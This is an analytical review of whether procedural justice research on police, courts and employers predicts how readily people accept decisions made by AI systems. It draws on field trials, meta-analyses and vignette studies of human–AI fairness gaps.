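# Do Procedural Justice Findings Predict Public Acceptance of Decisions Made or Enforced by AI?

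## What is procedural justice, and what would it mean for it to carry over to AI?

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes a decision and treats people in the process. It is distinct from the fairness of the outcome, since a defendant can think the trial was fair but the sentence too harsh. Psychologists began to study it systematically in the early 1970s, at first in simulated court cases and later among people who had dealt with real police officers, judges and employers. Their best-known finding is that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair, and researchers have since applied it in field trials with police. Public agencies and companies now leave some of these decisions to AI systems. Researchers have more recently begun to study whether fair procedure has the same effect there, but they often treat several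 different questions as one.

Suppose a woman applies to her city for help with the rent, but her income last month was over the limit. Before deciding, an official phones her and lets her explain that part of that income was a one-off payment of back wages (voice). The official refuses because she was over the limit, and sends a letter setting out the rule and how it applies to her figures (explanation). The official also visibly holds every applicant to the same limit (neutrality), is courteous and takes her situation seriously (respect), and leaves her believing that the city was trying to do right by her (trustworthy motives). The research suggests that she will accept the refusal more readily than a neighbour who got the same answer without a phone call. Acceptance here means willingness to go along with the decision, which some studies measure with a rating, some with a stated choice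 and a few with an action.

Now suppose an AI system makes the decision. It asks about her circumstances, applies the same limit and produces a letter in the same words. Nobody at the city has listened to her, though the system has in some sense taken in what she said. Whether that is enough depends on why voice and the other features of a fair procedure make people more willing to accept decisions. Psychologists have given two main explanations.

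### Procedure as a means to a better outcome

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker gave the earlier answer in a 1975 book. They distinguished two kinds of control that the parties to a dispute can have: process control, over the presentation of evidence, and decision control, over the verdict. In *Procedural Justice*, a 2015 handbook chapter on the history of the field, Bobocel and Gosse report that people in the simulated disputes rated a procedure as fairer when it left them process control, even though a third party alone gave the verdict. They therefore preferred the American kind of trial, in which each side presents its own evidence, to the European inquisitorial kind. The psychologist Robert Folger later named process control "voice".

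Thibaut and Walker's explanation was instrumental, in that people want a say because it gives them some indirect control over the result. If the woman can mention the back wages, the official might leave them out of the calculation.

Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure by six criteria. It should treat people alike and stay the same over time (consistency), keep out self-interest and preconceptions (bias suppression), rely on good information (accuracy), allow mistakes to be reversed (correctability), reflect the concerns of everyone it affects (representativeness) and fit accepted moral standards (ethicality). Most of this was conjecture at the time, but later studies supported it. Leventhal also assumed that people care about fair procedure because it tends to bring fair outcomes. If that is right, AI has no special disadvantage, because a program can be highly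 consistent and its decisions need not, in principle, be hard to correct.

Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), found that the two theories shared only one criterion, representation. He also interviewed 652 Chicago residents about recent dealings with the police or the courts, and found seven considerations that each contributed separately to their judgements of fairness. Five also appear in Leventhal's theory: the chance to state one's case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, the absence of bias, and ethical conduct. The other two were the officials' honesty and how hard they had tried to be fair. It is not obvious what would count as an AI system trying to be fair.

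In 1986, Robert Bies and Joseph Moag proposed a separate theory of explanations and courtesy, arguing that earlier work had neglected how decision makers behave while carrying out a procedure. In a study that Bobocel and Gosse describe, MBA students recalled a request that their boss had turned down. The more adequate they found the boss's explanation, the fairer they thought the boss and the less anger they reported. This finding is a correlation based on memory, and people may judge explanations more generously when they already like their boss.

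### Procedure as a sign of standing

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler doubted that self-interest could account for all of these findings. Their relational model (Tyler and Lind, 1992) holds that people infer their standing in a group from how its authorities treat them. Huo (2003) describes fair treatment as information about the quality of one's relationships within groups that matter to one's sense of self. *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution* (Tyler, Huo and Lind, 1999) attributes most of this information to three aspects of treatment: neutrality, trust in the authority's motives, and respect. The woman learns from the telephone call that the city counts her as a resident whose circumstances are worth an official's time, whether or not she receives any money. Fair treatment could therefore raise acceptance independently of the outcome, and Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) report that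 it does.

Both accounts explain why voice helps before a decision, so telling them apart requires testing voice that cannot change anything. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley did this in a 1990 experiment in which the experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

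If voice mattered only for its influence on the result, speaking too late to affect it should have made no difference. The gap between late voice and no voice is therefore evidence for something like the relational account. The gap between early and late voice fits the instrumental account, since only early voice could have influenced the result. So the experiment supports both accounts, and Lind and Tyler had expected the two motives to operate together.

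The value of late voice has limits. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out that people must feel heard, and that a hearing they regard as a sham does not convey respect. They also cite a 2002 study by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones in which speaking up lowered perceived fairness when people saw little chance of influence. A system that invites comments and then ignores them may therefore seem less fair than one that invites none.

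### What the two accounts predict for AI

On the instrumental account, procedural justice should carry over whenever the system can use what people say. The system must be able to take in information that its designers did not plan for, such as the back wages, and that information must be able to change the result. A scoring program that reads twelve boxes on a form fails the first condition. A conversational system could meet both, so the prediction depends on the date of a study and on what its participants believed about the technology. The instrumental case for a hearing before an AI is stronger than it was a few years ago. In 2022, Chen and colleagues supported their doubts about machine understanding with a 2017 test in which irrelevant, ungrammatical sentences cut some programs' reading accuracy from over 75% to 7%. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in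 emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) describes systems that approach human-level communication.

The account also implies that if people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tests this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects people's choices. Job seekers chose between hiring systems whose error rates and procedures varied independently. Most earlier studies held performance fixed, so they could not show whether people want procedure for its own sake or for the errors it catches.

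The relational account gives more reason to doubt that procedural justice would carry over to AI. An official who listens represents the city and is also a fellow member of it who could have been dismissive. A machine belongs to no community and, on the usual view, has no opinion of the applicant to express. Chen and colleagues trace a similar worry in legal philosophy. Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because it lets the affected party participate by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. On this view, a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot adjudicate. Jeremy Waldron ties the rule of law to treating people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

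Even so, the relational account predicts that some elements would suffer more than others. Neutrality might survive, or improve. The lawyer Anthony D'Amato suggested in 1977 that law could look more impartial if computers replaced judges, because computers would give the same result on the same facts whatever the litigant's race or wealth, provided nobody programmed them with a bias. That condition has proved hard to meet. Respect and trustworthy motives are the elements at risk, because both seem to require someone who holds an attitude.

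The relational account may still apply to AI if the institution confers standing and the machine only delivers it. A city that builds a real hearing into its software has shown some regard for its residents. Bies and Moag argued that people extend their judgement of how they were treated to the procedure itself only when they hold the organisation responsible, and not merely the individual decision maker. People can blame a rude official alone, but software offers no such individual to blame or thank, so its manner may reflect more directly on the institution. This could also work against AI, since an applicant might take the decision to automate as a sign that she was not worth a person's time. Tyler leans towards optimism. In *Online Content Moderation*, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) grant that voice, explanation and respect appear to conflict with a reliance on algorithms, but conclude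 from a review of studies that the conflict is not inherent. Tyler's view carries some weight because he is one of the model's founders, though platforms that remove posts are very different from courts.

The kind of decision may matter as well. Thibaut and Walker distinguished disputes about truth from disputes about the just division of resources, and placed all legal cases in the second group. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested this in three experiments and found that the public divides legal cases between the two. People saw a "whodunit" murder case as mainly about truth, and cases that compare someone's conduct with a reasonable person's as mainly about justice. They saw a tribunal as more legitimate, meaning more entitled to be obeyed, when its procedure suited the dispute. His tribunals were human, but the finding extends naturally to AI. Using a machine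 should reduce perceived legitimacy less when it checks whether a form arrived on time than when it judges whether a parent acted reasonably.

Testing late voice, where people speak only after it is too late to affect the decision, would also be informative for AI. If people rate an AI's decision as fairer after speaking to the AI this late, the reason cannot be that they influenced the outcome. If machines do not confer standing, the reason cannot be standing conferred by the machine either. The institution might still be conferring standing, or people might be responding to the machine socially whatever they believe about it.

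### Computers as social actors

That last possibility builds on earlier research. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply social rules to them without reflection while knowing that they are machines. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the experiments that followed. People returned a computer's politeness, brought gender expectations to computers with male or female cues, and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that computers warranted social treatment. In one study, people rated a computer more gently when that same computer asked for the ratings. Chen and colleagues therefore expect people to apply existing norms of procedural fairness to AI judges too, and to rate an algorithm as fairer if they can "speak" to it first. This effect would not depend on whether the machine understands them.

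It is unclear how far this holds today. The original experiments used simple computers with fixed rules, usually in a single session. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the founding study and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as though it were human. She suggested that the effect may occur only with new technologies. If so, people could respond to conversational AI this way now and stop as they get used to it. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the core assumption as still valid, but notes that desktop computers may be an exception and that the effect depends on context.

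Findings on conversational systems are mixed. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people are more direct with an AI than with a person, and that their politeness towards it wears off faster, yet they still judge polite systems to be more trustworthy. The trust finding is the relevant one for procedural justice, which concerns how an authority treats people. Kleinert et al. found that AI created more closeness than humans did in emotionally engaging conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. The applicant in the rent case knows that she is dealing with software. Closeness between strangers differs from a person's standing with an authority, so this finding is not conclusive, but it suggests that the right words can count for less when people know an AI produced them.

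Vignette experiments may also miss the social-actors effect, which is supposed to be automatic and to arise during an interaction. Much of the evidence on AI decisions comes from these experiments, in which people rate short written cases whose details vary at random. Participants read about a hearing before an AI but do not interact with one, so they may report what they believe about machines rather than how they would react to one.

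### Four tests

The typical experiment has a simple design. Researchers vary at random whether a human or an AI decides and whether the procedure includes some feature, such as a hearing, and they ask how fair it was. One equation describes the average ratings:

fairness = b0 + b1(AI) + b2(feature) + b3(AI × feature)

The variable AI is 1 when an AI decides and 0 when a human does, and feature is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The average rating of a human's decision without the feature is b0. The human–AI fairness gap is the rated fairness of an AI's decision minus that of an otherwise identical human decision. Without the feature, this gap is b1, which is negative if people rate the human's decision as fairer, as they did in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The feature adds b2 to the rating when a human decides and b2 + b3 when an AI does. The difference,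 b3, is the interaction effect.

"Does procedural justice carry over to AI?" can then mean at least three things: whether the feature helps when an AI decides (b2 + b3 above 0), whether it helps as much as it does with a human (b3 near 0), or whether it brings the AI up to the human level when both have the feature (b1 + b3 near 0). The table gives invented ratings on a seven-point scale. In every row, a human's decision scores 4.0 without a hearing and 5.0 with one, and an AI's decision scores 3.2 without a hearing.

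| Effect of a hearing before an AI | AI with hearing | Gain under AI (b2 + b3) | Interaction (b3) | Remaining gap (b1 + b3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.2 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Some help | 3.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Equal help | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Gap closed | 5.0 | 1.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

If people start out rating AI as clearly less fair than human decision-makers, a procedural feature that raises both ratings equally leaves the gap unchanged. To close the gap, the feature would have to help AI more than it helps humans, and neither the instrumental nor the relational account gives much reason to expect that. A study can therefore correctly report both that fair procedure improves ratings of AI and that people still rate AI as less fair.

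In the equal-help row, the AI with a hearing scores higher (4.2) than the human without one (4.0). Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting, and in the equation it requires b1 + b2 + b3 to be at least 0. This is the right comparison when the human process offers no hearing and the AI process would, but it does not show that people regard the two as equally fair when both offer a hearing or neither does.

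Failing to find a difference is not evidence that b3 is near 0. Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they set the largest change in a feature's effect that they would call negligible, 5 percentage points in the chance that a respondent chooses a system. They then checked whether the 90% confidence interval lay wholly inside that bound. They tested the interaction between procedure and error rate, but the same logic applies to b3. Most studies of b3 need such a test because b3 is estimated less precisely than the gain under AI. The estimate of b3 uses four group averages and the gain under AI uses two, so with groups of equal size and similar spread, the margin of error for b3 is about 1.4 times as wide. Also, if human decisions already score near the top of a rating scale, a feature has little room to raise their scores and will seem to help AI more.

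The equation describes ratings, and a fourth test is whether people act in line with their ratings. In *Common Law S4 Ep 4*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast episode, Tyler distinguished compliance from acceptance. He said people obey while a police officer stands in front of them, and the aim is for them to keep obeying after the officer leaves. Observed compliance can therefore come from fear of a fine rather than acceptance, and giving a high fairness rating does not require a person to act on it.

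People may also be poor at predicting what will shape their reaction to a decision. Tyler and colleagues asked 774 students in the United States, Hong Kong and Germany how they would handle an imagined dispute, and then about a real one they had been through. From this and three further studies, they concluded that people choose procedures by the outcome they expect but judge them afterwards by how they were treated. The imagined and real disputes also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the contrast. Most participants in research on AI choose between systems they have never faced or judge a decision about somebody else. If the pattern holds, such studies will give too much weight to accuracy and too little to respect. A better test would follow people subject to a real refusal and record whether they paid, appealed or broke the rule again.

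## How strong is the evidence for human authorities?

Researchers have tested whether fair treatment leads people to see the police as legitimate, and whether people who see the police as legitimate are more likely to obey the law. Legitimacy here means perceived legitimacy, the belief that the police are entitled to be obeyed. Researchers have studied people after real dealings with the police, but few have recorded what those people did later.

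### The Chicago surveys

Tyler set out this chain in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of the book by Hamilton (1991), describes how Tyler tested it. Interviewers spoke by telephone with a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984, for about 25 minutes each. A year later they called back a random subset of 804. To study the effect of personal experience, Tyler used only people who had dealt with the police or courts and had something at stake, which left 652 in the first round and 291 in the second.

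Tyler measured perceived legitimacy as a felt obligation to obey the police, together with trust in and support for legal institutions. According to *Procedural Justice in Policing*, legitimacy predicted whether people obeyed the law even after he controlled for age, gender, race, income and education. Tyler also compared legitimacy with people's moral views and their estimates of the risk of being caught. Hamilton reports that morality and legitimacy were the strongest predictors, and that fair procedures were a crucial source of legitimacy. Tyler measured compliance by asking residents how often they broke everyday laws, such as those on speeding and parking, rather than by observing their behavior.

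These correlations are consistent with the chain, but also with other explanations. Someone brought up to respect authority may both rate police officers generously and keep to the speed limit. A habitual speeder gets stopped more often and may come to resent the police as a result, so the lawbreaking would precede the resentment. Controlling for age or income rules out neither possibility. The second interview helps because Tyler knew what people had thought of the police before their latest encounter, but other things in their lives could have changed that year. Hamilton admired the data but warned that the statistical models built on them were "theories, not facts". Other models might have fitted equally well, and the results from the repeat interviews, which used the smallest samples, most needed replication.

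### Trials at the roadside

Random assignment addresses these alternatives. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reported the first field trial to assign fair treatment at random in short police encounters, the Queensland Community Engagement Trial. Between December 2009 and June 2010, Australian police breath-tested drivers at 60 roadblocks, and officers at 30 of these, chosen at random, used a new script. The usual test took about half a minute at most and involved little conversation. Officers with the script explained that they were stopping cars at random (neutrality), described their concern about the harm drunk drivers do (trustworthy motives), asked for drivers' views (voice) and thanked them for their time (respect).

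Drivers who heard the script were more satisfied with the police than the comparison group, with a Cohen's d of 0.18. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.18 means the average driver in the script group was more satisfied than about 57% of the comparison group. The researchers measured compliance by asking drivers whether they had done as the officer told them, and for this d was only 0.07.

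CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*, a profile on a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, gives some reasons for caution. Drivers returned only 13.2% of the 21,000 questionnaires. Among respondents, 17.4% of those who heard the script said the stop had changed how they thought about the police, compared with 12.5% of the others, but they weren't asked whether their opinion had improved or worsened. Slightly more of those who heard the script also said their views on drink-driving had changed (18% against 15%), but the script's warning about drunk drivers could explain that difference even if procedural justice had no effect.

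Most of the Queensland drivers had done nothing wrong and could drive on. Nusret Sahin and colleagues ran a harder test in Adana, Turkey, where every driver in the trial had been speeding and got a ticket. A senior officer sent each car at random either to officers who followed their usual routine or to officers with a script. Officers using the script gave local figures for deaths and injuries, invited the driver to comment, and stressed that the radar was accurate and that everyone over the limit got a ticket, whatever their social position. Researchers interviewed 458 drivers immediately after they received their tickets. CrimeSolutions reports that drivers who heard the script viewed the encounter more favourably, but their general views of the police were not significantly different, so the site rates the programme as ineffective. The improved view of the encounter is more relevant to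 the narrower question of whether people take an unwelcome decision better.

Other police trials and evaluations found effects in the same direction. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a systematic review that pooled 40 evaluations of police interventions with at least one element of procedural justice. The odds that people reported fair treatment were 1.47 times as high with the intervention, and the odds that they reported satisfaction or confidence were 1.75 times as high. If half the comparison group were satisfied, for example, about 64% of the intervention group would be. The odds ratio for perceived legitimacy was 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and was not statistically significant. It is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the others.

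### Why the Scottish trial failed

The attempt to repeat the Queensland trial in Scotland went badly. During a road safety campaign in the winter of 2013–14, MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, sorted Scotland's 20 road policing units into similar pairs. In each pair, one unit chosen at random began to give drivers a set of messages about fairness and a leaflet. Because drivers had also filled in questionnaires before the change, the researchers could calculate a difference in differences:

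effect = (after − before, in units with the messages) − (after − before, in the other units)

The estimated effect of the messages was negative for all seven outcomes. Ratings of fair treatment and satisfaction rose in the comparison units but not in the units that used the messages, and these two differences were significant only at the 10% level. General trust in the police and perceived legitimacy did not change significantly. Drivers returned 816 of 12,431 questionnaires, and two comparison units supplied 39% of the replies. The evidence that the messages did harm is therefore weak, but they clearly did not reproduce the gains in Queensland.

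One likely reason is that Scottish officers already tended to explain the stop and put drivers at ease, which left less to add. At least 80% of answers to each question about the encounter were favourable. The ordinary Queensland breath test included almost no explanation or reassurance.

Another possibility is that the officers did not deliver the messages as planned. MacQueen and Bradford (2016), in *Where did it all go wrong?*, interviewed 55 officers from the units concerned. The researchers had wanted officers to work the messages into natural conversation, but officers in nine of the ten units had received a three-point order to hand out the questionnaire and leaflet and to use a prompt card as a script. Some refused to use the card, and one gave up after a week because drivers laughed. The trial also began eight months after a contested merger of Scotland's eight police forces, when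 many officers already distrusted senior management. Resentment of another order from above may have affected how they treated drivers.

Posch (2020), in *Prying open the black box of causality*, reanalysed the data and saw signs that the design of the intervention was responsible instead. The effect was fairly consistent across the trial, whereas uneven delivery should have made it vary. But the two accounts may be compatible, because a distorted instruction could have had a consistent effect if nine units received the same one.

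Posch also found support for the theory in the failed trial. He estimated how much of the intervention's effect passed through drivers' sense of fair treatment. The intervention made the stop seem less fair, which reduced drivers' felt duty to obey the police and their sense that the police shared their values. This fits the theory's prediction that perceived legitimacy falls when perceived fairness does. However, the researchers had randomised the messages, not the drivers' sense of fairness, so this conclusion assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both fairness and legitimacy. Posch judged the estimates moderately robust to violations of that assumption.

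### From one encounter to the police in general

The Turkish result suggests that people can appreciate how one officer treated them without changing their mind about the police. Sahin, Caplan and colleagues (2025) found broader effects in a newer US trial, *Enhancing Procedural Justness of Encounters Through Substantiation (EPJETS)*. Police in two New Jersey cities stopped 1,423 drivers for speeding between November 2022 and June 2024. At each stop, the officer drew a card from a shuffled stack to determine whether the driver got the usual treatment or a fairer protocol. Drivers who got the protocol trusted the police slightly more (4.62 against 4.47 on a five-point scale, d = 0.19) and felt slightly more obliged to obey them (4.43 against 4.31, d = 0.22).

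The team took more care over how officers delivered the script than was possible in Scotland. They used language models to compare 1,078 transcripts of body-camera recordings with the script, and found that officers' words were closer to it in the stops where they were supposed to use it. But the protocol also gave drivers crash statistics and access to the video of their own stop, so we cannot attribute the gains to fair treatment alone. About 55% of drivers completed the survey, at the roadside straight after the stop, so we don't know whether the effect lasted even a week. Some drivers may also have felt obliged to obey because an officer was still nearby.

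Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested whether training officers affected whole neighbourhoods. They randomly assigned half of 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston to officers with 40 hours of procedural justice training, and the other half to officers without it. Observers who rode along on 129 shifts, without knowing which officers had been trained, rated the trained officers as fairer overall (d = 0.39) and less often disrespectful (d = −0.51). The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests.

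Surveys before and after the nine-month programme showed no significant difference in how procedurally just or legitimate residents thought the police were. Residents of the streets with trained officers did become less likely than others to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. The result on force depends on the researchers' use of a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the expected direction. With an ordinary two-sided test, it would narrowly miss significance (p of about 0.06).

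Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the usual account of how police gain legitimacy. But their test was demanding, because they surveyed residents in general, many of whom may never have met a trained officer, and because untrained officers still supplied roughly half the police time on those streets in two of the three cities. The New Jersey researchers questioned people minutes after a personal encounter. The trials' different results may reflect whom the researchers asked, and when, as much as any disagreement about the theory.

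### From fair treatment to obeying the law

Recorded crime in the American trial fell even though perceived legitimacy did not rise. During the programme, streets with trained officers had 14% fewer recorded crime incidents than the comparison streets. Calls from the public about crime did not differ significantly, and neither did recorded incidents in the six months afterwards. Fewer arrests could alone reduce the number of recorded incidents, since officers write up both. But the estimated fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where police made few arrests in either group. If crime did fall, something other than a general rise in perceived legitimacy probably caused it.

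In 2017, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged this part of the theory, disputing the common view that research had shown that fair treatment by police makes people more willing to obey the law and so reduces crime. Tyler defended the theory the same year, arguing that the research as a whole supported it. After reviewing newer studies, Nagin and Telep (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*. They were especially sceptical that fair treatment would reduce crimes such as assault and theft, which almost everyone thinks are wrong in themselves. They still saw fair treatment as valuable in its own right, but made only modest predictions about its effect on obedience to the law. Telep also helped run the American trial, published two years after that article. Its crime results are more favourable to the policy than the article was, but no more favourable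 to the proposed mechanism.

A 2019 meta-analysis pooled 64 studies to estimate three paths: from perceived procedural justice to perceived legitimacy, from perceived legitimacy to compliance, and directly from perceived procedural justice to compliance. All three were statistically significant, but the direct path was weak. In studies that followed the same people over time, only the first two remained significant.

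This finding is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem, because Tyler claims that fairness works mainly through legitimacy. The size of that indirect effect is a × b. The direct path, c′, measures only the remaining effect, so it could be zero even if fair treatment increased compliance. The more serious weakness is that most of the data were correlations between people's own perceptions and behaviour. Following people over time, as in Chicago, makes it clearer which came first but does not rule out a common cause.

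Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, continue to defend Tyler's position by arguing that regulation depends largely on people's willingness to consent, and that threats can undermine people's own commitment to the rules. Tyler (2025), in *Legitimacy-based policing*, contrasts his approach with late-twentieth-century policing, when departments designed policies themselves and relied on force to deter crime.

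An older objection still applies to both works. In *The limits of procedural justice*, David Thacher accepts that people who think procedures are fair also tend to see legal authorities as legitimate. But he finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to police more fairly will substantially increase public cooperation, or that fair procedures increase it more than fair outcomes do. The New Jersey trial only partly answers this objection. The researchers write that the protocol improves compliance with police directives, but they measured what drivers said about obeying and cooperating. Records of later behaviour would be better evidence. One Queensland trial has used such records for drivers who received a letter with a speed-camera fine.

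### When the decision is unwelcome

Most of these trials average the responses of people who got good outcomes and people who got bad ones, which may hide the effect that matters most for acceptance. In 1996 the psychologists Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed results from 45 independent samples, many of employees facing decisions such as layoffs and pay cuts. They found that fair procedure was more strongly related to people's reactions when the outcome was bad.

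Take the woman who applied for help with her rent, and suppose that applicants rate their acceptance from 1 to 7. These numbers are invented:

| Outcome | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure | Gain from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application approved | 6.2 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Application refused | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The same pattern appears down the columns. A refusal lowers acceptance by 3.7 points if the procedure was unfair, and still lowers it by 2.5 if it was fair. One explanation is that people who are refused look for a reason and examine the procedure, while people who get what they wanted have little need to. Another is that satisfied people already give ratings near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for fair procedure to raise them.

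Most drivers pass a breath test, so it is unlikely to show large effects, and the small gains in Queensland may understate what fair treatment does for people who are refused something. The Turkish trial is closer to that situation because every driver got a ticket. But fair procedure does not necessarily matter more as outcomes get worse. Hamilton doubted that authorities could keep people patient by letting them speak freely once they were too short of food. Tyler himself had noted that revolutionary leaders tend to complain much more about who gets what than about procedure.

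### What to expect when AI decides

If procedural justice works the same way with AI, the safest prediction is that people will rate a particular decision more favorably if they get a hearing, reasons or respectful treatment. The gain should be larger after a refusal and where the usual process offers little more than a notice. It should be small where people already feel well treated, as in Scotland.

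The roadside trials suggest a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Experiments with written cases could easily produce larger effects, because two texts can differ more sharply than two real police stops. But if the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size takes about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total, so smaller studies could easily miss one.

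Predictions about perceived legitimacy should be more cautious. One fair decision by an AI system might make people think slightly better of the agency that uses it, as in New Jersey, or leave their opinion unchanged, as in Turkey. There is even less support for predicting a change in behaviour, because most of the evidence is self-reported, even for human police.

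## Do people judge a decision as less fair when an AI makes it?

On average, people judge a decision as slightly less fair when an AI makes it, but the gap varies so much between kinds of decision that the average is a poor guide to any one kind. The gap tends to be larger in law and welfare than in business.

### Early disagreement and a small average

*Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 studies of how fair people think algorithmic decisions are. Fourteen of the 39 studies in the review's 2021 preprint compared humans with algorithms directly, and their results conflicted. People rated algorithms as fairer in a study of university admissions, but rated humans as fairer in several studies of criminal justice and hiring, mainly because they thought algorithms ignored context and anything hard to quantify. Two studies found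 no significant difference.

Some of this conflict may come from how researchers asked about fairness. When one team asked people in Germany and the United States about separate aspects of a fair procedure, participants rated algorithms higher on consistency and humans higher on personableness. Consistency is part of neutrality, and personableness is close to respect. Seven of the 39 studies relied on a single question about fairness, which left each participant to decide how much weight to give each aspect.

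In a later meta-analysis of *(Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 management studies with 7,818 participants and found that people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants and covered a much wider range of reactions to AI, including emotions and behaviour as well as judgements. On average, people reacted less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations. This gap is about the size of the gain from fair treatment in the roadside police trials, though the two figures measure different things.

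The team's statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives averages of −0.45 for law and public safety and −0.40 for social welfare, against −0.12 for operations and management. The first two averages are based on only 28 and 15 of the 440 effects. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would usually fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new study could find a large gap in either direction without contradicting the average. The average was −0.27 when the human alternative to AI was an expert and almost exactly zero when it was not. Judges and benefits officials are experts, so the comparison with experts is the relevant one for their decisions.

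*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people favoured AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the decision did not seem to call for individual attention. If either condition failed, they favoured humans (d = −0.50). The woman whose back wages put her over the limit for rent help needs someone to notice that her month was unusual, so her case fails the second condition. The pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks, though. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study and how much individual attention the task needed, so the ratings reflect the coders' impressions and not those of the original participants.

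### The kind of decision

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reports the experiment that drew most attention to the type of task. In September 2016, Lee recruited 228 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs. Each read about one workplace decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. Those in the algorithm groups first read that algorithms are rules a computer follows and that this one decided without human intervention. Everyone then rated how fair the decision was to the worker, from 1 to 7.

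| Decision | Manager | Algorithm | Human–AI fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | −0.31 |
| Calling in café staff | 3.96 | 3.61 | −0.35 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | −1.58 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | −2.72 |

Lee classed the first two tasks as mechanical and the last two as needing human skills. She concluded that people saw managers and algorithms as equally fair at mechanical tasks, because neither difference in fairness ratings was statistically significant. But the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, too few to establish equality. For maintenance work, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.3.

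The large gaps for shortlisting and evaluation surprised Lee, who had expected people to prefer an algorithm for decisions where a manager's bias could do the most harm. Participants said that software would search for keywords, miss qualities that cannot be counted and misread a caller's tone of voice. These objections concern what software could do in 2016, and they carry less weight against current systems. One participant said that the applicant "shouldn't be judged by science or mathematics", and better technology would not address that objection. Participants also often called the human's decision fair because deciding was the manager's job, even though the text gave no evidence that this manager did it well.

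Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, had a far better sample. In July 2021 they surveyed roughly 3,930 members of a German panel recruited by random sampling. Each person read one case from each of four settings: banking, employment, early release from prison and support for the unemployed. People rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than mainly human ones, and how strongly they wanted human involvement depended on the setting. Because a computer program supplied information even in the mainly human version, the study compared a program that decides with an employee who consults a program, which is probably the more realistic choice for a public agency.

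Acceptance of AI also varies with the type of legal dispute. In *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable an AI adjudicator would be in 46 disputes. The ratings fell into two clusters. People strongly preferred a human for disputes about personal relationships, and were more open to AI for disputes about institutions and procedures, though they still did not prefer it in most of these. The same division appeared in a second sample of 596 people. This fits the suggestion, drawn from Sevier's work on human tribunals, that using a machine reduces legitimacy less when it checks a deadline than when it judges a parent's conduct. However, the strongest predictor of acceptance was what people expected of AI, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation (η² = 0.252), so someone with low expectations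 may reject AI for almost any dispute.

The difference between task types is smaller in the pooled data than in Lee's experiment. *Descriptive Statistics* gives −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zehnle and colleagues classed about 80% of their effects as objective, so that category probably includes many decisions that call for individual attention. If so, Qin and colleagues' distinction may be a better way to divide the tasks.

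### Accuracy

Many vignettes omit the decision maker's error rate. Participants may then rate an AI as less fair only because they assume it makes more mistakes than a person, in which case the gap would disappear if they learned that it doesn't.

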